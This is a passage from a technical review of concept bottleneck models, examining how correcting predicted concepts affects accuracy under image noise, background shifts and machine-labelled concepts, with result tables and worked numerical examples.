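If a plain CBM passes concept probabilities to its label predictor, correcting every concept replaces them all with the oracle's 0s and 1s, so noise in the image can no longer affect the answer. The model's curves for clean and noisy images must therefore end at the same point.

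In a CEM or a Hybrid CBM, the extra information that remains after a correction also comes from the image. If the image is noisy, this information can take values that never occurred in training.

In an invented example, a hybrid model distinguishes species A, which has a hooked bill, from species B, which doesn't. It calculates

s = 4 × hooked bill + u − 2

and predicts A if s is above zero. On the training photographs, the unlabelled value u always lies between −1 and 1, so it can't outweigh the bill. For a noisy photograph of an A bird, the encoder outputs 0.2 for the bill and −3 for u. The score is 0.8 − 3 − 2 = −4.2, and the model predicts B. Correcting the bill to 1 raises the score to 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, which still gives B. Without u, the corrected score would be 2, and the prediction would be right.

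Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues looked for this effect in a CEM by drawing a two-dimensional map of the label predictor's inputs. Clean and noisy bird photographs occupied different regions of the map, even after full correction.

### Salt-and-pepper noise

The main test used salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen colour values to their maximum or minimum. The noise changed up to 10% of the values in each test image. At the 10% level, about a quarter of the pixels had at least one altered value, because each pixel has three colour values.

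The table shows accuracy before any correction and after full correction. One of the models is a post hoc CBM with a residual channel.

| Data | Model | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | Plain CBM | 71.0% → 98.0% | 14.4% → 98.0% |
| | Post hoc, with residual | 71.8% → 88.1% | 4.3% → 50.3% |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | Post hoc | 75.8% → 73.8% | 14.2% → 73.8% |
| | MixCEM | 88.7% → 98.0% | 16.7% → 83.7% |
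| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | CEM | 80.1% → 90.6% | 32.9% → 75.3% |
| CelebA, 6 concepts | ProbCBM | 31.7% → 63.0% | 12.9% → 63.0% |
| | MixCEM | 35.5% → 69.2% | 11.8% → 62.5% |

After full correction on CIFAR-10, a plain CBM reached 89.3% accuracy on both clean and noisy images. The CEM scored 1.3 points higher on the clean images but 14 points lower on the noisy ones.

The largest gap was on noisy versions of the animal photographs with only nine concepts. MixCEM was up to about 48 points more accurate there than the CEM, and up to 41 points more accurate than IntCEM, a CEM whose training simulates sequences of corrections. If the 48-point gap was at full correction, the CEM reached only about 36%. The nine true concepts alone are enough for about 76%, so the CEM would have been much more accurate using only those concepts and not the image.

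On noisy images, the plain CBM comes close to its accuracy on clean images only if the user corrects many concepts. With a fifth of the concept groups corrected, its accuracy on bird photographs was 38% on noisy ones and 80% on clean ones. With three fifths corrected, or about 17 of the 28 groups, it was 92% on noisy photographs and 95% on clean ones. On noisy animal images, correcting three fifths of the groups raised its accuracy from 16% to 94% when the model had all 85 concepts.

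Correction did harm the post hoc CBM without a residual channel on clean animal photographs. Its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.3% after the oracle corrected a fifth of the concept groups, and recovered only to 73.8% after full correction. On noisy photographs, full correction raised accuracy from 14.2% to 73.8%. The corrections probably erased leaked information that was useful on the clean images but mostly misleading on the noisy ones.

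### A minimum for accuracy after correction

Intervention harm compares a model with its own starting point, so it doesn't reveal a model that improves too little. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore proposed a lower bound. After a user has corrected the concepts in a set S, the model should be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that sees only those corrected values:

A_S ≥ E[max_y P(y | c_S)]

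A_S is the model's accuracy after the correction, and the right-hand side is the accuracy of always choosing the most probable label given c_S. A model could meet this modest standard by ignoring the image. The post hoc CBM with a residual channel falls far short of it on noisy bird images. Corrections raised its accuracy from 4.3% to only 50.3%, even though the 112 true concepts are enough to identify every species.

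To estimate the bound, the researchers trained a small neural network on true concept values, replacing unknown ones with 0.5. Among the models that can make up for missing concepts, only MixCEM usually stayed near or above this benchmark on noisy images, though it fell below on CIFAR-10 and for part of the CelebA curve. With 60% of the CelebA concepts corrected, MixCEM's accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 39.4% for the benchmark. The researchers attribute these shortfalls to errors in the two datasets' concept labels, which make the concepts hard to learn.

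The benchmark is probably too low for a user's first few corrections, when most concepts are still hidden. Each of the 112 concepts had only a 25% chance of being hidden during training, so almost no training example had most of them hidden.

The CelebA results also suggest this. The researchers report that MixCEM beat the benchmark on noisy faces, with 62.5% accuracy after full correction. But ProbCBM reached 63.0% at that point using only the six true concepts. An ideal classifier given those concepts must do at least as well, so MixCEM didn't really exceed the bound. It did exceed it on the animals with nine concepts, where its 83.7% accuracy is well above the roughly 76% that the true concepts allow, so it must have found useful information in the noisy images.

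### How MixCEM limits the damage

MixCEM stands for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model. Like a CEM, it has a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept, but it builds each vector from a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. The "present" vector is

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x)

Here c̄⁺ is the same for every image, r⁺(x) is a residual vector computed from the image x, and p is the predicted probability of the concept. H(p) is the entropy in bits, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when p is 0.5. The model therefore shrinks the residual when its concept prediction is uncertain. This should help on noisy images, where the researchers found that concept predictions were much more uncertain.

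In the hooked-bill example, suppose u is the residual for the bill. The prediction of 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72, so u shrinks from −3 to −0.83. After the correction, the score is 4 − 0.83 − 2 = 1.17, and the model correctly predicts A.

This protection fails if the encoder is confidently wrong. With a prediction of 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08, so u shrinks only to −2.76. The corrected score is −0.76, and the model still predicts B. To make the probabilities reflect the model's real uncertainty, the researchers recalibrate them on held-out images after training. But those images come from the same source as the training data, so this doesn't guarantee good calibration on noisy images.

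Training also prepares the model to work without its residuals by switching some of them off at random and adding a label loss computed from only the fixed vectors and the true concepts. This makes the fixed vectors as informative about the label as possible. Like L_int, the added loss teaches the model to respond to corrections, even without a concept loss.

Before correction, MixCEM was at most about 2 points less accurate than the CEM on clean images. Training it on the bird dataset took about 50 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for the CEM.

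As with salt-and-pepper noise, MixCEM did better than the CEM and IntCEM on blurred, rotated and rescaled images. On test images shrunk to a quarter of their size, it was up to about 20 points more accurate than either model after full correction.

Another test trained models on handwritten digits and evaluated them on photographed house numbers. Each example had eleven digits, and the task was to predict whether their sum exceeded a quarter of the maximum possible sum. The concepts identified only five of the digits. After full correction, MixCEM's AUC on the house numbers was about 31 points above the CEM's, but only 7 above IntCEM's and 3 above ProbCBM's. The gap to the CEM is weak evidence about the effect of changing the digits, because the researchers struggled to get CEMs to perform well on this task at all.

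Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues name two remaining weaknesses. First, if the noise makes a concept unreadable even to an expert, nobody can correct it, and its misleading residual may stay in the model. The experiments don't test this, because the oracle takes its answers from the dataset, however noisy the image is. Second, MixCEM doesn't always regain its clean accuracy when concepts are missing. On the animals, its accuracy ended at 83.7% with noise and 98.0% without it.

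### Birds with new backgrounds

Even an image without noise can mislead a model. Koh and colleagues created the TravelingBirds dataset in 2020 by placing the CUB birds on new backgrounds. Each species has its own type of background in the training images and a different type in the test images. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, appear on aircraft carriers in the training images and in saunas in the test images.

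A model can learn to recognise this species by the aircraft carrier. If that information is in a residual channel, correcting the concepts for the bird's wings and bill doesn't remove it.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the models on TravelingBirds with all 112 concepts and with the 22 concepts used in CUB-Incomplete. With 22 concepts, MixCEM was the most accurate model on the changed backgrounds before and after corrections. After full correction, it was more than 10 points ahead of IntCEM. MixCEM and IntCEM were the only models that stayed above the benchmark in both versions of the task.

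With all 112 concepts, the plain CBM, the hybrid and ProbCBM were more accurate than MixCEM before any correction. The researchers suggest that values or vectors with a fixed meaning stop a model from using the background. This explanation fits the plain CBM and ProbCBM but not the hybrid, whose residual channel can carry information about the background.

In the 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga still accepts that leakage may severely weaken corrections when images change in ways like these, and that it may encourage a model to rely on misleading cues such as backgrounds. Espinosa Zarlenga replies only that such cues are a problem for neural networks in general. The case for benign leakage is therefore strongest when users give a model the same kind of images it was trained on.

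### Replacing the whole vector

Another remedy is to remove everything that came from the image from a concept's vector when a user corrects that concept. *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) does this by replacing the vector with a fixed "present" or "absent" one, as ProbCBM does.

V-CEM adds a training penalty that keeps the vectors it computes from the image close to the fixed vectors. Part of the penalty is half the squared distance between the two. If the fixed vector for "smiling" is (2, 0.5) and a photograph gives (2.4, 0.9), this part is ½ × (0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.16. V-CEM would behave like a CEM without the penalty and like a plain CBM with a very heavy one.

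To test corrections, De Santis and colleagues mixed random noise into the inputs:

x̃ = (1 − θ)·x + θ·ε

Here ε is random noise and θ sets its share. A CEM barely responded to corrections on noisy inputs, while V-CEM responded about as well as a plain CBM. On clean faces, V-CEM and the CEM were both 64.5% accurate before correction, compared with 51.0% for the better of two plain CBMs.

V-CEM probably loses this advantage as users correct more concepts, because its fixed vectors, like ProbCBM's, can't carry information about missing concepts. Even on clean images of the animals, ProbCBM reached only about 76% accuracy with all nine concepts corrected, while MixCEM reached 98%. Removing the extra information is therefore safest when the concept set is nearly complete.

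### Letting the image choose a formula

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) limits the image's influence in a different way. Its label predictor contains formulas, called experts, that use only the concept values; the experiments used one to five. A separate network, the selector, uses the input to choose which formula to apply. After full correction, the noisy input can affect the answer only through this choice, whereas in a CEM it still affects every number in every vector.

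The correction tests used the same kind of noise as V-CEM's tests, with θ = 0.1. The formula-searching version reached its near-zero regression error on these noisy inputs, so the selector must have chosen suitable formulas despite the noise. But 10% noise is mild, and stronger noise could make the selector choose a wrong formula. Correcting the concepts wouldn't change that choice, and users can't see why the selector made it.

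The effect of a wrong concept also depends on the form of the formula. Some earlier models use logical rules that require every listed condition to hold, so a single wrong concept can break a rule. These models were wrong almost every time on datasets with more than 100 concepts. If each of 100 concepts is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all of them are right in 0.6% of cases. Correcting 50 of them raises this to 8%. A weighted sum is less fragile because one wrong concept changes only one of its terms.

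## Everyday images with concepts labelled by machine

In most of the experiments so far, the oracle entered concept values that people had recorded. Nobody has recorded such values for most large collections of everyday photographs, so researchers often let a language model choose the concepts and a vision model label the images. Some of the resulting "true" values are wrong. Others depend on the class that the bottleneck model is supposed to predict, which can make a correction look more useful than it is.

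### How machines write the list and fill it in

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a common way to get concepts for both. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, a language model, for the most important features for recognising each class, the things people usually see around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then dropped phrases that were long or that nearly matched a class name or another phrase. This left 143 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 4,751 for ImageNet.

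The concept list depends partly on chance. Of five lists generated for CIFAR-100, any two shared on average only 48% of their combined concepts, even when phrases with similar meanings were counted as the same.

A second model, such as CLIP, then labels the images. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Almudévar and colleagues used it to label CIFAR-10 images with 64 of 143 concepts that came from GPT-3. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) point out that the scores for a concept may vary only between 0.1 and 0.3, so it is hard to tell whether a given score is high. Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the scores into yes-or-no labels, and images close to it can easily get the wrong label.

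The other option is an object detector. For the multimodal model, the researchers used OWLv2, which searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes. They used it to search each picture only for the concepts listed for its true class, and set all other concepts to 0.

People then checked 453 pairs of images and concepts. They agreed 90.7% of the time when the detector had found a concept. They also judged 72.9% of the concepts to be present when the detector had never searched for them but the CBM had scored them highly. The labels mark these concepts as absent, so an oracle that "corrects" one of them to 0 usually replaces a right value with a wrong one.

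OWLv2 also often gets actions wrong. It may accept "dog resting beside a frisbee" for an image of a dog jumping for a frisbee, because both objects are in the image. In a test with 236 false phrases of this kind, it accepted 97%, while the language model GPT-4o accepted 19%. Better labelling models should therefore remove some of these errors.

### When more corrections mean more errors

Almudévar and colleagues tested corrections on CIFAR-10, the CUB birds and the AwA2 animals, and found that correcting several concepts can raise the error of an ordinary CBM. Models that restrict the information in each concept score did better, though on AwA2 corrections had almost the same effect on all the methods.

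Almudévar and colleagues attribute the harm to leakage. Even when every label is right, a correction also overwrites whatever else the score contains.

An invented example shows why the harm may appear only after several corrections. A model tells cats from dogs by adding its scores for "fur", "tail" and "four legs". Every animal has all three, but the encoder scores each concept 1 for cats and 4 for dogs. A cat's total is therefore 3 and a dog's is 12, and the model predicts "dog" when the total is above 7.5. Correcting a concept to "present" sets its score to 2. A dog's total falls to 10 after one correction and 8 after two, so the prediction is still right. After three it falls to 6, and the model predicts "cat".

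On the birds, Almudévar and colleagues tested a remedy that pulls the score of every present concept towards 3, which would leave little room for such a difference. Galliamov and colleagues use a penalty with a similar aim, and on the birds it lowered all six of their leakage scores for a jointly trained hard CBM.

Almudévar and colleagues show their correction results only as graphs, but Park gives numbers for CIFAR-10. A *label-free CBM*, which learns its concepts from CLIP instead of recorded labels, was 85.0% accurate before correction, 83.7% after 10 corrections and 76.7% after 50. Its accuracy averaged 66.2% over the whole curve, so it must have kept falling after 50 corrections. A hard CBM trained with concept labels for a tenth of the images rose from 85.3% to 87.6% over the same 50 corrections.

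Correction could hurt the hard model too. When the training data contained only a small share of the concept labels, both it and Park's own model lost accuracy once the oracle had corrected nearly all 143 concepts. Wrong labels could contribute to this. The recorded values also don't seem to determine the class fully, since a plain CBM stayed below 90% in the noise experiments even with every concept corrected.

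Label-free models may have a more basic problem. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a "linearity problem" that lets recent CBMs bypass their concepts entirely. Many of these models calculate the concept scores as W_C·φ, where φ is a list of image features and W_C is a matrix of weights. A linear label predictor W_F then gives the class scores:

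W_F·W_C·φ

Let W be the best linear classifier on the features. If there are at least as many concepts as features, then for almost any W_C, even a random one, some W_F makes W_F·W_C equal to W. CLIP's features can be as few as 768 numbers, while ImageNet has 4,751 concepts. Such a model can therefore match the direct classifier's accuracy even if its concept scores are meaningless, and there is no reason to expect that replacing a score with the concept's true value would help.

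### Deleting concepts that look irrelevant

Bénard and colleagues tested a different kind of edit on CIFAR-10. They took 175 concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and used CLIP's scores as the concept values. They then compared a linear label predictor with their own, the Hoeffding CBM (HCBM), which replaces each weight with a curve:

score of a class = constant + Σ_j f_j(score of concept j)

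The curves come from an ensemble of decision trees. Both models used about ten concepts per class, and some of these were odd. For example, the linear model counted "horse's foot" and "feline" as evidence for a frog.

The researchers picked out the concepts that clearly didn't belong and set their contributions to zero for every test image. The linear model's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1%, and HCBM's from 96.2% to 95.1%. They deleted 13 concepts from the linear model and only five from HCBM, but the linear model still lost about four times as much accuracy per deleted concept.

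This measures how much a model relies on concepts that people consider irrelevant. It doesn't measure the benefit of replacing predicted concept values with true ones, because nobody did that. A small drop is a good sign, since it means the model relies little on irrelevant concepts, but it doesn't mean that correcting the model's concepts would improve its predictions.

Deleting a concept can exaggerate how much a model relies on it. In another test, the training photographs of beds mostly contained cats, while the test photographs contained dogs. Deleting the "cat" concept lowered the linear model's accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%, and HCBM's from 87% to 82%. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied fully on the cats, but before the deletion it had recognised most of the test beds, which appeared with dogs.

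A likely reason is that CLIP gives "cat" a middling score even when there is no cat. If a picture of a bed with a dog scores 0.4 for "cat" and the concept's weight for "bed" is 10, deleting the concept lowers the "bed" score by 4 and may leave the other classes unchanged. HCBM's curves often start at zero, stay nearly flat at low scores, and then rise steeply at a threshold, so deleting a concept changes little for a picture that scores below the threshold.

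On images of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, deleting the background concepts lowered the linear model's accuracy from 67.8% to 50.0%. Retraining the model on the remaining bird concepts raised its accuracy to 71.6%, so those concepts were sufficient, but the old weights no longer suited them.

### Raising the concepts labelled as present

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests edits that differ from image to image. The model classifies a picture by comparing its concept scores with those of each class name. The main edit adds a fixed amount to the score of every concept labelled as present:

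new score = old score + s·δ

Here δ is the 90th percentile of the positive scores and s sets the strength. With s = 0.5, this is the correction described earlier for CUB. The labels used there also came from the detector, not the crowdworkers, and covered 370 machine-made concepts.

| Change to the concept scores | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Raise labelled concepts, s = 0.5 | 87.1% | 83.2% |
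| Raise labelled concepts, s = 1 | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| Raise labelled concepts, s = 2 | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Raise shuffled concepts, s = 0.5 | 81.1% | 53.5% |
| Delete all unlabelled concepts | 50.7% | 52.5% |
| Replace all scores with the labels | 49.4% | 58.6% |

On ImageNet, the mildest edit corrected 41% of the errors and made 2.7% of the right answers wrong. The shuffled version, a *permutation control*, lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and CUB, so the gain can't come from raising arbitrary scores.

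*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a weaker control. It edits one concept at a time, choosing the most influential concept, the most influential one absent from the image, or a random active one. The random edits had almost no effect, which the paper presents as evidence that the concept's meaning matters. But a random concept usually contributes less, so editing it should have less effect regardless of its meaning.

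The permutation control also has a limitation, because shuffling removes the labels' dependence on both the picture's contents and its true class. The labels depend on the class because the detector searched only for concepts on the true class's list. Suppose the model mistakes a barber chair for a barbershop, and the picture shows both a footrest and a striped pole. If "footrest" is only on the barber chair list and "striped pole" only on the barbershop list, the detector never looks for the pole. Raising the labelled concepts then favours "barber chair" partly because the true class determined which concepts could be labelled.

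The paper describes this labelling only for the training images, but the test labels were probably made the same way. If so, the second test also partly reveals the answer. Another result suggests that this effect could be large. Deleting every concept outside the true class's list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%. That edit uses the true class but no information about which concepts the picture shows, and it gained 4.6 points, almost as much as the 5.3 from raising the labelled concepts. The researchers call it a diagnostic, not a way to make predictions.

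A better control would be to raise random concepts from the true class's list, whether or not the picture shows them. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from knowing the class. The researchers could also have the detector search every image for all the concepts, which would take longer but remove the hint about the class.

Replacing all the scores with the labels, the closest of these edits to a full correction, caused endpoint harm of 32 percentage points on ImageNet and 18 on CUB. The researchers attribute this to losing the sizes of the scores, to inputs unlike the training data, and to concepts the detector missed. The table suggests that missing labels matter most on ImageNet. Accuracy was almost as low when the unlabelled concepts were deleted and the labelled ones kept their original scores.

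Deleting the concepts outside the class's list helped, so the damage probably came from deleting concepts on the list that the detector hadn't found. Some of these may have been visible, and the model may have inferred others from the rest of the picture, as an encoder can infer a bird's hidden leg colour from its species.

### Adding a phrase to a caption

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, a vision-language model writes several captions for each image, and a filter removes class names before the text classifier receives them. The researchers repeated their bird test, which adds the true class's top-ranked concept to the captions, on two other datasets, again using only the 20 classes with the most errors. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flower photographs and from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100, gains similar to the 13.8 points on the birds.

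The researchers ranked the phrases by erasing each one from training captions and measuring how far the score of the true class fell. They therefore inserted the phrase that the classifier most strongly associated with the true class, whether or not the photograph showed it. This was almost equivalent to restoring the class names, which they had carefully removed.

The test usefully measures whether the classifier responds to the evidence it weights most heavily, but not the benefit of correcting a mistake. Even with this hint, the net reduction in errors was only about a quarter to a third. Inserting the top phrase of a random wrong class would show how easily a phrase can push the classifier towards any answer. Estimating what a user could achieve would require someone who doesn't know the class to choose the phrase from what they see in the photograph.
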